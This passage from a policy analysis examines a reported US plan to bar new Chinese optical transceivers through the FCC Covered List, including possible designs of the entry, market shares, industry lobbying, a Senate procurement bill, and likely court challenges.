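Analysts interpret Reuters's August story differently. Cignal AI thinks it hints at a ban based on which company makes the module. According to *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念*, a commentary that Guancha republished on 5 August, Reuters reported a plan that might first restrict all new foreign models and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. The November story does not settle this, because it refers to both "imports from China" and "Chinese optical transceivers".

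The FCC could use a producer-based entry like Huawei's, which would also cover products a company makes in its factories abroad. Such an entry would be hard to avoid through rebranding, because the FCC reads "produced by" broadly. According to the law firm Covington (2025), the phrase includes any company with "substantial responsibility for or control over any major stage" of a device's creation, so one device can have several producers.

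This answers two of the questions Cignal AI raised in August. Innolight uses the TeraHop brand outside China. A TeraHop module assembled in Malaysia, with a Marvell signal processor and Lumentum lasers, would still count as Innolight's if TeraHop is its affiliate. A module that Innolight made and Cisco sold under its own label would very probably count as Innolight's too. Naming Innolight could therefore stop some American-brand products, but it would not affect Chinese competitors that officials had left out.

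An entry could be stricter still if it named producers as well as a place of production. The drone entry also covers DJI and Autel products made in the United States, and joint ventures or licensing deals with American manufacturers, according to Mondaq's *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. If the transceiver entry followed that model, an American factory could not make new Innolight designs under license.

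Another option is to cover transceivers produced in China, whoever makes them. No existing entry does this, and officials would have to decide which step of production counts. A module might be designed in Suzhou, assembled in Thailand and run on firmware from both places. Origin under customs law often depends on where a product last underwent a substantial change, but the Guancha commentary points out that the FCC has not generally adopted that test. The router determination counts design and development as well as assembly. If a transceiver determination did the same, moving the last stage of production out of China would not be enough to avoid the ban.

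The ban could cover transceivers produced in any foreign country, which is the option closest to recent practice and the one Arnold & Porter expects. Officials could still aim the ban mainly at China by exempting non-Chinese suppliers. Morgan Lewis notes that one Conditional Approval can cover a class of devices, such as everything a particular company produces. The government could therefore list all foreign-made transceivers, approve those from Coherent and Lumentum, and reject Innolight's.

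This is the most likely of the three designs because it would fit both the FCC's recent entries and the plan in the Guancha commentary.

### The "domestic end product" test

An entry based on foreign production must define "foreign." In July the agencies took a definition from the federal purchasing rules, 48 CFR 25.101(a). An inverter or robot is "foreign-produced" if it would not qualify as a "domestic end product." According to the *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* alert, this definition applies only to those two products, although the FCC has proposed using it for all location-based entries.

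The test has two parts for most manufactured goods. A company must make the product in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of the product's total component cost. Components of unknown origin generally count as foreign. The 65% threshold applies to items delivered from 2024 to 2028. The purchasing rules raise it to 75% in 2029, when Morgan Stanley expects 3.2T modules to spread widely.

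Transceivers would have difficulty meeting the second part. Marvell and Broadcom design their signal processors in the United States, but contract chipmakers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them. A chip made in Taiwan is a foreign component even if it carries an American brand.

Suppose a company in Texas assembles a module from parts that cost $400 (all prices here are invented). The signal processor costs $120 and comes from Taiwan, the lasers and other optical chips cost $150 and come from American factories, and the circuit board, housing and small parts cost $130 and come from China. The American share is $150 out of $400, or 37.5%, so the module fails. If the company switched to an American board, housing and small parts at the same price, the share would rise to 70%, and the module would pass in 2028 but fail in 2029.

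Law firms differ on how the rules ease requirements for commercially available off-the-shelf products. Morrison Foerster writes as though all such products count as domestic. Morgan Lewis explains that only the component test is generally waived and that the place of manufacture still matters. Morgan Lewis's reading is better, because under Morrison Foerster's, a standard robot made in a Chinese factory would count as domestic.

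The waiver could exempt the Texas module from the ban whatever its parts cost, but only if the module counts as an off-the-shelf item. The purchasing rules define that as an item that companies sell commercially in substantial quantities and offer to the government unmodified. A standard 800G module probably meets that definition, but a new 3.2T model may have no sales yet, and a module built to one cloud company's specifications may never qualify.

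The test only separates American products from all others, so it cannot define an entry limited to China. Modules made in Suzhou and Thailand would both count as foreign. The factory's ownership does not matter either, so if Innolight built modules in the United States that met the test, an entry based on foreign production would not cover them.

### Four products under each version

The table below applies each version of the entry to four hypothetical new 3.2 Tbps products, none of which has an equipment authorization or Conditional Approval. The switch has an American brand, is assembled in the United States, and contains permanently built-in optical parts that Innolight made in China.

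| New product | Entry names Innolight and Eoptolink | Entry covers production in China | Entry covers production in any foreign country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innolight module made in China | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Innolight module made in Thailand | Blocked | Allowed if only assembly counts; probably blocked if design counts | Blocked |
| American-brand module assembled in Malaysia | Allowed, unless a named company made it or one of its logic-bearing parts | Allowed, unless an important stage took place in China | Blocked |
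| Switch with built-in optics from Innolight | Allowed if the entry covers only transceivers; blocked if it covers all communications equipment from Innolight | Probably allowed, unless the entry includes built-in optics | Probably allowed, unless the entry includes built-in optics |

If the products ran at 1.6 Tbps and the entry started at 3.2 Tbps, it would not block any of them for their speed or origin.

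The module from Thailand matters most commercially. The analyst Neil Shah writes in Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) that Chinese companies often carry out final assembly, testing and shipping for American customers in Southeast Asia. If an entry covered only modules assembled in China, it could miss much of what Innolight sells to American data centers. Innolight's dominance helped prompt the policy, so there is good reason to expect officials to name producers or include all foreign production.

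A footnote in the FCC's Covered List limits category entries to equipment capable of causing one of the harms listed in the Secure Networks Act. Even a very simple module would probably not be exempt, because the Act's catch-all test is so broad.

### Optics built into switches

A pluggable transceiver sits at the edge of a switch, so electrical signals have to cross the circuit board to reach it. At higher speeds, crossing the board wastes more power and distorts the signal more. In co-packaged optics, manufacturers put small optical engines in the same package as the switching chip, and the fibers run almost directly to it. In near-packaged optics, the engines sit on the circuit board close to the chip. Both designs do the work of a transceiver without a separate pluggable module.

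*China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026), a note by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, warns that FCC restrictions could extend to these engines and to the switches that contain them. Officials would have to word the restrictions to cover them. An entry for "optical transceivers" might not include an engine not sold as a transceiver, and the FCC's component rule would fill that gap only in some cases.

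A speed threshold would be awkward here as well. A 51.2 Tbps switch could use eight engines of 6.4 Tbps or thirty-two of 1.6 Tbps. Both versions carry the same traffic, but a threshold of 3.2 Tbps per engine would cover only the first. If the threshold applied to the whole switch, it would cover both.

It is also unclear whether the ban would cover the lasers. Many co-packaged designs keep them in a separate plug-in unit at the front of the switch, where engineers can easily replace a failed laser. The unit supplies steady light, and the engine beside the chip adds the data. Cignal AI thinks a ban could affect such units if companies assemble them in China. But the units do not convert data, so they do not fit the usual definition of a transceiver, and they have no data rate to compare with 3.2 Tbps.

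These details will matter more by 2028. If the ban covered only pluggable modules above a threshold, manufacturers would have a reason to build Chinese optics into switches just as the restricted generation reached the market.

### The Chinese manufacturers

Zhongji Innolight is the world's largest maker of optical modules. Cignal AI estimates that it earned $2.6 billion from optical components for data communications in the first quarter of 2026, or 34% of a $7.7 billion world market. Its share was 25% a year earlier. More than 60% of its business is with the largest American cloud companies. It has added factory capacity in Thailand, and Cignal says Chinese suppliers are also expanding in Indonesia.

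Eoptolink came second, at $1.1 billion, or about 14% of the market. It too has expanded in Thailand. Innolight and Eoptolink are especially important to Google, which needs more than six million modules of 800G and faster in 2026. Guancha's November report cites a TrendForce estimate that the two companies will receive nearly 80% of those orders.

HG Genuine is much smaller: Cignal AI estimates that the three companies together hold 51% of the market, which leaves HG Genuine with about 3%. Source Photonics, which manufactures in China, has a further single-digit share. Other Chinese suppliers include Accelink and Cambridge Industries Group, which exports to North America. TFC makes optical parts that go into other companies' modules, so a ban on transceivers might affect it only through its customers.

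Chinese companies began moving production abroad long before the planned ban. LightCounting's *Chinese transceiver vendors dominated the market in 2023* (2024) traces the start of this shift to US tariffs on goods made in China. A company can avoid those tariffs by moving a factory to Thailand, but the move would not exempt it from a Covered List entry that named the company.

After Reuters's August story, Innolight pointed out that the FCC had issued no document, Eoptolink said it could not verify the report, and TFC said it was assessing the possible impact, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026). A DIGITIMES headline put the sell-off in Chinese optical suppliers' shares at $19.1 billion. The news does not seem to have hurt demand. On 6 November, Innolight reported that orders from its main customers already covered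 almost all of 2027.

### The American companies and their factories

An American brand would not necessarily escape the ban, because the main American suppliers also manufacture abroad.

Coherent had about 17% of transceiver revenue in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research, which ranked it ahead of Eoptolink. Cignal's ranking for early 2026 is different, partly because Eoptolink has grown quickly and partly because the two research firms measure somewhat different markets. Some of Coherent's factories are in China, so an entry based on production in China could block new modules from those plants, while an entry that named only Chinese companies would not.

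Lumentum got about 6% of its revenue from finished modules, but it is much more important as a supplier of lasers, including to Innolight and Eoptolink. It re-entered the module business by buying Cloud Light. Cignal AI says Lumentum manufactures outside China. In March 2026, Lumentum bought a North Carolina plant to make lasers, but Guancha reports that large-scale production there will not begin until 2028. American-made lasers would help a module meet the 65% test, but the test would still require the module to be assembled in the United States.

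Applied Optoelectronics, a Texas company, had $81 million of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or about 1% of the market. It plans to raise its capacity for 800G and 1.6T modules from almost 330,000 a month to more than a million by the end of 2027. Guancha reports that slightly less than 30% of that capacity will be in Texas, and the rest will depend on plants in places such as Taiwan and the Chinese city of Ningbo. An entry based on production in China would put new modules from Ningbo at risk but might still allow imports of Innolight's modules from Thailand.

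Many American suppliers also use contract manufacturers. The largest beneficiary of a China-only ban might be Fabrinet, which has big plants in Thailand and makes modules for Nvidia and others. TrendForce's *AI Optical Interconnect Boom Drives U.S. Firms to Expand Southeast Asia Outsourcing* (2026) reports that American suppliers are sending more production to Southeast Asia, partly for geopolitical reasons. A ban on all foreign production would penalize companies that had moved out of China as well as those that had stayed. The industry's lobbying focuses mainly on whether alternative suppliers could replace Chinese volume.

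### Two thirds, 60% or 56%

News reports give different figures for China's share of the market, mostly because research firms measure different things.

| Published share | Research firm | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About two thirds | Counterpoint Research | Number of modules that Chinese companies shipped in 2025 |
| About 60% | Counterpoint Research | Revenue from transceivers for data communications in 2025 |
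| About 60% | Cignal AI | Revenue from optical components for data communications in early 2026 |
| 56% | TrendForce | Estimated contract manufacturing capacity of Chinese module makers in 2026 |

Counterpoint's two figures are compatible. If they cover the same products, Chinese companies sold two thirds of the modules and earned 60% of the revenue, so their average price was about a quarter lower than other companies'.

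TrendForce's 56% is Chinese companies' share of world production capacity, and their share of actual sales may be higher or lower. Martindale's headline on Tom's Hardware called it "global market share", which makes it look like an estimate of the same thing as Counterpoint's. TrendForce also calculates that three exporters, Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group, will have 46% of world capacity.

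Xinhua's *From optical modules to chips* (2026) reports, citing LightCounting, that Chinese companies hold more than 60% of the market and make up seven of the ten largest suppliers. The Foundation for American Innovation counted eight Chinese companies among the top ten.

These shares include what Chinese companies make in Thailand, so they overstate what a ban on production in China would cover, unless the ban also applied to modules designed in China. If an entry named Innolight and Eoptolink, Cignal's revenue figures suggest that it would cover companies supplying about 48% of the current world market by value. If an entry covered all foreign production, the published Chinese shares would not be relevant, because most American-brand modules would be covered too. None of the figures measures American imports, but the Chinese share of those imports is unlikely to be small, because American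 cloud companies buy so much from Innolight.

### Innolight and the Pentagon's list

In June 2026 the Department of War added Innolight to its list of companies it considers to be Chinese military companies operating directly or indirectly in the United States. Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 requires the department to publish this list every year.

The main legal consequences concern the department's own purchasing. Section 805 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 has barred it from signing new contracts with listed companies since 30 June 2026. From 30 June 2027, the section also bars it from buying their goods or services through other suppliers. This second restriction has an exception for components, which might cover an Innolight module inside another company's switch.

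Private companies can still buy from Innolight despite the Pentagon's listing under section 1260H. The listing does not block imports, cancel or prevent an FCC equipment authorization, freeze the company's assets or stop Americans from owning its shares. It also does not put Innolight on the Covered List, because section 1260H deals with a company's connections to the Chinese military, not the risk from its equipment.

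The June listing could still help put Innolight on the FCC's list, because the Department of War is also one of the agencies that can make a national security determination. It could use the evidence behind the June listing to argue that Beijing might misuse Innolight's modules, then send the FCC a determination naming the company. The department would have to make that argument separately, but it would already have researched Innolight's ownership and military ties.

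The Pentagon's list would be a poor way to define "Chinese". Reuters identified only Innolight as a listed transceiver maker, so a ban based on the list might leave out Eoptolink, which sells to many of the same customers. The House Select Committee on China seems to want a broader ban, since its post supporting the plan urged the FCC to keep out all new transceivers linked to China.

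## Public comment, lobbying and the timetable

The FCC has held no formal comment period on the planned ban, and it does not need one to add a product to the Covered List. Companies and trade groups have therefore tried to influence the draft through letters, private meetings and the press.

The FCC gives companies more opportunity to comment on restrictions on products it has already approved than on restrictions on new ones. Akin Gump's *FCC Seeks Comment on Limiting Continued Importation and Marketing* (2026), a law firm's alert of 7 August, describes two proceedings on whether to stop imports of listed devices that already have an equipment authorization. One concerns equipment that the FCC listed on 22 December 2025, the day it listed drones. Drone makers can therefore argue against an import ban on their authorized models, although they had no such chance before the FCC blocked their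 new ones.

The docket on the component proposals is the closest thing to a public forum on transceivers, and its comment period ended in September. INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association whose members build networks, cloud facilities and data centers, filed comments there. The FCC has to consider these comments when it decides on the component proposals, but it doesn't have to consider them before listing transceivers.

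### Letters to the FCC

ITI, the technology trade group, wrote to the FCC on 13 August, nine days after Reuters's first story, to urge it not to list optical transceivers. In the passages Reuters quoted, ITI stressed the "potential effects that supply disruptions could have" on data center construction and American leadership in AI, and did not dispute that the modules pose a security risk.

According to Guancha, ITI also wanted the FCC, if it had to act, to restrict only companies that were already on a relevant government list. The effect would depend on which list ITI meant. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies includes Innolight, so a ban limited to that list would still affect the largest supplier. The Covered List includes neither Innolight nor Eoptolink.

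The FCC may not be able to grant ITI's main request. It considers itself bound to list equipment once it receives a national security determination, so a letter to the FCC is most useful while officials are still drafting. An earlier appeal had little visible effect. In CCIA's *Multi Association Letter to Chairman Carr on Covered List Expansion* (2026), dated 20 May, a coalition of trade associations objected that the FCC had gone well beyond the powers Congress gave it and was treating American companies as security risks merely because they manufactured abroad. Ten weeks later, the FCC listed foreign-made inverters and robots.

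### Meetings at the White House

Microsoft and a handful of other companies met staff of the National Security Council and of the White House's science and technology office, and described the supply problems that a ban would cause. Two sources told Reuters about the meetings. AsiaOne reported that they took place "weeks after" the August story, and Kitson (2026), in *Microsoft opposes proposed US ban on Chinese data centre components*, puts them in September. Microsoft declined to comment, and the names of the other companies are not public.

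Lobbying the White House made sense because it convened the interagency body behind the four recent product listings. If the same body is preparing a determination on transceivers, White House officials can still delay it, narrow its definition or drop it.

These meetings are also harder for outsiders to follow, because the FCC's lobbying disclosure rules do not cover meetings with White House staff. The public learned of them only when Reuters reported them in November.

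Supporters of a ban, such as the House Select Committee on China, have also argued for one. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm, told Reuters that transceivers "definitely pose a risk" and that the supply chain should be secure "from the get-go", according to Tom's Hardware (2026). His point about timing has some merit, because each year of construction adds Chinese modules that somebody might later want to replace.

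### The shortage argument

John Miller, ITI's general counsel, told Reuters that a ban could nearly halt data center construction. He said many cloud companies have already bought their AI chips, which could "just sit there waiting around un-utilized" without transceivers to connect them.

Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers, counts 1,427 American data center buildings in operation, 537 under construction and 2,670 planned, according to Guancha. Microsoft has 35 data centers under construction and 134 planned. Guancha also cites an estimate by the investment bank Nomura that Microsoft needs three to four million 800G modules in 2026.

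A recent delay at Microsoft shows how networking equipment can hold up a site. In late October the company said some computing capacity it was renting from other firms would arrive late. It had asked for network upgrades to run newer AI models, and the existing equipment could not meet the new requirements. One supplier, IREN, moved its target to January 2027 while it waited for the remaining equipment. Guancha does not say that transceivers were the missing parts, so the case supports Miller's general point but does not prove that transceivers are the bottleneck.

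A partial shortage would probably slow a cluster down before it left chips completely idle. The cluster of 100,000 accelerators described earlier needs about 600,000 transceivers, 200,000 of them for the top layer of switches. If the operator were 100,000 modules short, it could halve the capacity of that layer and still connect every accelerator. Jobs that stayed within one part of the cluster would run normally, but jobs spread across all of it would spend more time waiting for data. This is closer to Counterpoint Research's warning of higher costs and lower accelerator utilization, reported in *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (Stanciuc, 2026).

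Two large makers of networking equipment gave the starkest warnings, speaking anonymously in Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*. One said a ban would "effectively halt progress" on data centers in the United States because nobody there makes transceivers in volume. The other expected either slower construction or higher prices. Guancha later described these warnings as public, but Fierce Network had called the vendors "silent in public". Their anonymity makes it harder to judge what they stood to lose, since they may buy modules from the companies a ban would affect.

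Fierce Network also reported that the government was working on a ban on all Chinese-made transceivers, whereas Reuters's sources had described a ban on new models. The first vendor's prediction makes more sense under the broader ban.

### How long replacement would take

Published estimates range from more than a year to a decade, partly because they answer different questions.

Cignal AI thinks contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet would need years to replace supply from Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine with production outside China, because the industry already cannot meet demand. Fierce Network's two vendors estimated that moving production to the United States would take two to three years for a rushed start and perhaps five to ten for the whole supply chain. The state-run Science and Technology Daily's *Banning New Chinese-made Optical Transceivers Is a Blunder* asserted that American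 firms could not replace the Chinese volume within 12 to 24 months, but did not identify the research behind that figure.

Alper reports that the Foundation for American Innovation, which regards dependence on China as a danger, also concludes that Coherent and Lumentum lack the scale to replace Chinese suppliers. Its agreement is significant because it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Consultant Brian Levine of FormerGov told Schuman that Innolight and Eoptolink reportedly supply most of the 800G modules in Nvidia's AI clusters.

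Even after a manufacturer builds a new factory, customers test the output of the new production line before they place large orders, and according to Lumentum's annual report, some buy only small samples until then. Moving an existing product to another factory can also require new tests. Customers must also check that the module works reliably with their switches and software.

Skilled workers are also scarce. According to a study cited by Guancha, the American photonics industry, which makes optical and laser equipment, will need about 42,000 more technicians by 2030. Applied Optoelectronics has postponed new production lines in Texas by several months because transformers and cables have not arrived. Data center builders, which the factory is meant to supply, are contributing to the delay by competing for the same electrical equipment.

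Materials are a further constraint. The American-listed company AXT makes wafers of indium phosphide, the material used to make the lasers, in Beijing. Coherent paid AXT about $22 million in advance this year to secure supplies, and Lumentum agreed to a first deposit of $43.5 million. China has required export licenses for the material since February 2025. It might respond to a ban by withholding them, which could slow the expansion of American factories.

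Price could be an obstacle even after the factories open. One vendor told Fierce Network that customers expect to pay 5% to 7% more for American-made equipment, but manufacturers expect it to cost about 25% more. The vendor also feared that large cloud companies would buy up the limited supply and leave broadband and wireless operators without enough.

### The replies

The strongest reply to Miller is that the ban would cover only new models. The chips that cloud companies have already bought will mostly go into networks designed around modules now on sale, which Chinese factories could keep shipping unchanged after an ordinary listing. The chips Miller described are therefore among those such a ban would affect least.

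But this protection would be weaker during a shortage. Manufacturers may then have to substitute parts, and a listing could block the altered modules. A ban without a speed threshold could therefore reduce supply within months, even if it did not stop shipments on the first day.

The reported 3.2 Tbps threshold would remove most of that immediate risk. The dispute would then move to 2028 and be about how many 3.2T modules companies outside China could make. There appears to be no published estimate of that number, so neither side can show that the extra time would be enough.

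American production is growing, and the federal government is helping to pay for some of it. Electronics360 reports that Coherent has signed a letter of intent for funding under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing. In October, the American company Starman and a Taiwanese partner announced a $45 million joint venture to make 800G and 1.6T modules in the United States. They expect to need at least six months to reach volume production. Guancha reports that the chip company Marvell plans to buy Lumentum at a valuation of about $115 billion, but the deal would not close until the first half of 2028 and would not by itself add capacity.

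The market research firm LightCounting found in August that shortages were pushing cloud companies to use five to seven suppliers instead of two or three, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* (2026). It also found that growth at Coherent and Lumentum was catching up with that of the leading Chinese suppliers.

Applied Optoelectronics has a four-year agreement to supply an unnamed cloud company with 800G modules and lasers from December 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *AOI’s Multi-Year Tier-1 Hyperscaler Deal with Forecasted Demand Exceeding Committed Volumes* notes that the deal includes minimum purchases and requires domestic manufacturing. In a separate agreement signed in October, a customer promised Applied Optoelectronics at least 10% of its 1.6T orders until May 2029, if the company can deliver them. Such contracts let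 a manufacturer borrow money and build capacity, although a 10% share leaves most of that customer's orders to other suppliers.

Production volumes still fall well short of demand. Google and Microsoft together need more than nine million modules in 2026. Applied Optoelectronics can now make about four million fast modules a year, roughly Nomura's high estimate for Microsoft's 800G needs alone. If the company reaches its 2027 target of a million a month, its Texas plants would make somewhat less than 3.6 million of the annual total.

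The case against an immediate ban on all Chinese modules is therefore convincing, because nobody has the spare capacity to replace them. The case is much weaker against a ban that starts with 3.2T. Even then, manufacturers must decide soon whether to build for 2028 without knowing what the ban will cover. Cignal AI points out that contract manufacturers would invest only if they believed Washington would not reverse the policy six months later. By leaving the scope unclear, officials may be discouraging the investment that would make a ban less costly.

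Vendors quoted by Fierce Network asked for more incentives and less compulsion. One praised the government's $42.5 billion broadband program, in which the Commerce Department asked manufacturers what they could realistically make in the United States before applying domestic production rules. Officials could hold similar talks about transceivers without opening a formal comment period.

### The Senate bill on sensitive federal systems

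On 25 September, Republican senators John Cornyn and Dave McCormick and Democratic senators John Fetterman and Ruben Gallego introduced a narrower bill, S.5548. It would stop federal agencies from buying Innolight and Eoptolink transceivers for national security systems. It would not affect what private companies buy for their own data centers.

The bill would also cover the two companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, and devices containing their components, software or firmware, according to the Russian technology site SecurityLab. An American-brand switch containing an Innolight part could therefore be barred from a sensitive federal network. The secretaries of commerce and defense could add other manufacturers they considered linked to adversary governments.

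The Williamsport Sun-Gazette reported that the sponsors modeled the bill on an existing restriction on government purchases of semiconductors. That restriction, part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023, covers chips from the Chinese manufacturers SMIC, ChangXin Memory and Yangtze Memory. The new bill would take effect five years after becoming law. During that time, the Commerce Department would have to study production capacity in the United States and allied countries and plan an alternative supply chain. Agencies could get renewable waivers for parts they couldn't buy from other suppliers.

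Switch makers often certify only certain modules for their equipment, which can keep other suppliers out. According to Guancha, a provision in the draft calls for agencies to allow compliant third-party modules, so that such certification does not prevent them from changing suppliers.

Opponents of the planned ban can cite the bill's five-year delay, since even senators who distrust Chinese transceivers thought a small group of government buyers would need that long. But the bill would be harder to comply with than the ban, because it would also stop purchases of existing models.

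The Senate has referred the bill to its Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. There is no sign of a vote. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then. The sponsors could try to attach it to the annual defense bill, as Congress did with the semiconductor restriction, or introduce it again next year.

### Timeline, July to December 2026

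In the table, "official" marks actions the government took publicly, "reported" marks information from news organizations, and "forecast" marks events that someone expects or intends.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | FCC adopts the component rule and related proposals | Official |
| 28 July | FCC lists foreign-made inverters and robots, one day after receiving the determinations | Official |
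| 4 August | Reuters reports the planned ban | Reported |
| 13 August | ITI asks the FCC not to list transceivers | Reported |
| 20 August | FCC narrows the inverter entry; its updated list has no entry for transceivers | Official |
| September | Microsoft and others meet White House officials | Reported; exact date unknown |
| 14–15 September | Trade press says Chinese transceivers have avoided FCC restrictions | Reported, but about the component rule |
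| 25 September | Senators introduce S.5548 | Official |
| 13 October | Component rule takes effect | Official |
| October | Morgan Stanley tells clients that officials are considering a 3.2 Tbps threshold | Reported |
| 10 November | Reuters says the FCC is still working on the ban | Reported |
| 6 December | No FCC document on the planned ban has come to light | Status on that date |
| By 31 December | Officials publish the ban | Forecast, from the aim reported in August |
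| 2028–2029 | Production of 3.2T modules grows, then installation spreads | Forecast by Morgan Stanley |

The FCC adopted the component rule three weeks before ITI sent its letter, so the September headlines did not reflect a lobbying victory. DIGITIMES, which ran one of those headlines, had warned in August that the same FCC document created new compliance risks for transceivers (Li, 2026, *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers*).

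Officials could still meet their year-end target. The holidays need not delay the FCC, which listed drones three days before Christmas last year. Unlike with drones, however, Congress has set no deadline for transceivers, so nothing happens automatically if officials miss their target.

The November story did not repeat the target, and it reported that a basic question, the speed threshold, was still under consideration. Trade relations with China give officials another reason to wait. Cignal AI noted in August that the administration had exempted transceivers from its 2025 tariffs, and that the Commerce Department had shelved restrictions on Chinese data center equipment after a trade truce in October 2025. Cignal did not expect the ban to last and left its market forecast unchanged. With less than four weeks of the year left, publication in 2027 looks at least as likely as in December,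 and officials may still abandon the plan.

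## Where the ban could be challenged in court

Opponents can't sue over a draft, so they will have to wait until the FCC publishes the ban. If the agency uses a staff notice, as it did for drones, routers, inverters and robots, they will also have to appeal to the commissioners before a court will hear the case.

### From a staff notice to a court

A company that objects to a final FCC order can ask a federal appeals court to set it aside. Under the Hobbs Act, it has 60 days to file, either in the D.C. Circuit or in the circuit where it is based. Microsoft and Google could therefore both file in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast.

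Under 47 U.S.C. 155(c)(7), a company that wants to challenge a notice from the Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau in court must first appeal to the full Commission by filing an application for review within 30 days. The government argued in the FCC's *Respondents' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed against the drone maker DJI, that a company must also wait for the commissioners to rule before going to court.

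The D.C. Circuit accepted that reading on 9 July 2026 in *Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania, et al. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026), a dispute over a television merger. It dismissed appeals against a staff order because the commissioners had not yet ruled on it. The court also declined to order the FCC to rule faster, because the law sets no deadline for such rulings, the delay was only three months, and the agency expected to act by the end of the year. The court's order is unpublished and does not bind the Ninth Circuit, but it follows older D.C. Circuit decisions.

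The FCC took until May 2025 to answer an October 2022 request from China Unicom, a Chinese telephone carrier, to reconsider its place on the Covered List. If a company appealed a transceiver listing in January 2027 and waited as long for an answer, it could not go to court until August 2029. Morgan Stanley forecasts that data centers will be installing 3.2T modules widely by then.

Opponents could ask a court to suspend the ban in the meantime, but they would have to show irreparable harm. In the July order, the D.C. Circuit required harm that is "certain and great, and actual and not theoretical". A manufacturer with a redesigned 800G module ready to ship might meet that standard, but one whose first 3.2T module is due in 2028 probably could not.

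If the commissioners adopted the ban themselves, companies could go straight to an appeals court without the wait. An importer could also object later, if the government sued it for penalties, though few companies would import banned modules just to get that chance. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Hobbs Act does not require trial judges in enforcement cases to accept an agency's reading of a statute.

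### The challenges already under way

DJI's case is the main test of this route. On 21 January 2026 the drone maker asked the FCC to reconsider its listing, and on 20 February it also petitioned the Ninth Circuit. In its *Petition for Review of a Ruling of the Federal Communications Commission* (2026), DJI claims that the agency exceeded its statutory authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process.

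The government asked the court on 6 March to dismiss the case as premature. DJI replied in its *Petitioners’ Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the Secure Networks Act requires "the Commission" to list equipment. If a bureau's notice is not an act of the Commission, DJI argued, the bureau had no power to issue it. This argument is probably wrong, because the Communications Act gives staff decisions the same force as the Commission's own but still requires an appeal to the commissioners.

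DJI also pointed out that the law only requires a party to file that appeal before going to court, and doesn't mention waiting for an answer. The D.C. Circuit gave a good response in its July order, which is that under the same provision, the time limit for going to court starts when the FCC announces its rulings on all such appeals.

DJI's constitutional argument may be harder to dismiss. If staff can ban whole categories of products and the commissioners can postpone court review indefinitely, the staff hold the kind of power that the Constitution reserves for properly appointed officers. DJI said there was no record that the full Commission had approved the bureau chief's appointment. A transceiver maker could make the same argument against a bureau notice, though the commissioners could weaken that argument by voting on the listing themselves.

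DJI asked the Ninth Circuit to pause the case for six months, until about November, so that the FCC could act first. No ruling on the motion to dismiss was publicly known by 6 December. At the FCC, DJI submitted an outside firm's security assessment of two of its drone systems, and the agency took comments on it until 28 August, according to the FCC's *Opportunity for Comment on Ex Parte Filing by SZ DJI Technology* (2026). No decision on DJI's request is publicly known either.

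The company expects the listing to cost it more than $1.5 billion in 2026. Nearly half of that comes from 14 products whose authorizations the FCC set aside because it had granted them in the 30 days before the listing. Wiley's *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* notes that the agency never announced which devices these were. Most transceivers use the SDoC procedure, in which the FCC doesn't grant an authorization, so the agency would need another way to undo a last-minute declaration.

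DJI's petition challenges the listing of its own products, so the Ninth Circuit could decide the case without ruling on location-based entries. Autel, the other drone maker that the December notice singled out, has raised that issue in an application for review. An FCC notice of 6 March quotes Autel's objection to an "industry-wide classification untethered to any entity-specific determination". There is no known lawsuit over the router, inverter or robot listings.

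Hikvision has a separate case in the D.C. Circuit over the FCC's October 2025 rules. It argues that Congress gave the agency no power to pull equipment off the market after authorizing it (Dreid, 2026, *FCC Overstepping Authority In Device Denials, Hikvision Says*). The FCC contends that the company has no standing to challenge the rule on modular transmitters (Dreid, 2026, *Hikvision Lacks Standing In FCC Fight, DC Circ. Told*). The case was still pending in June. If Hikvision won its argument about the agency's power, buyers of existing Chinese transceivers would have less reason to fear a later ban on those too.

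### What the court decided in Hikvision

The closest precedent is an earlier case that Hikvision and Dahua, another Chinese camera maker, brought against the FCC's 2022 ban on authorizing their equipment. Their lawyers argued that security cameras do not meet the Secure Networks Act's requirement that equipment be "essential" to providing broadband, according to Communications Litigation Today's *D.C. Circuit Judges Appear Skeptical of Chinese Video Surveillance Manufacturers* (2023).

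In *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2024), Judge Pan wrote for a three-judge panel that Congress had settled the dispute over the companies' cameras when it passed the Secure Equipment Act in November 2021. The cameras were already on the Covered List, and the FCC proposal that Congress cited by docket number mentioned both companies. By ordering the agency to stop authorizing equipment on that list, Congress approved the list as it stood. Any earlier mistake by the FCC no longer mattered, so the court did not decide whether the companies were right.

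Transceivers were not on the list in November 2021, so the government could not use this argument to defend a new entry. Pan added in a footnote that the court expressed no view on the FCC's authority under the Secure Networks Act and did not decide whether Congress had also approved the agency's reading of it. Innolight could therefore make the argument that failed for the camera makers.

Hikvision and Dahua did persuade the court to strike down the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure" as arbitrary. Congress had restricted their cameras only for certain uses, including the surveillance of such infrastructure. The FCC's definition covered anything "connected to" sixteen sectors of the economy or fifty-five national functions, such as supplying water. The agency never explained why everything connected to the food industry, for example, was critical, and at the hearing its lawyer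 could not name any infrastructure that the definition left out. The companies also could not work out which sales would be legal. The FCC adopted a new definition in July 2026.

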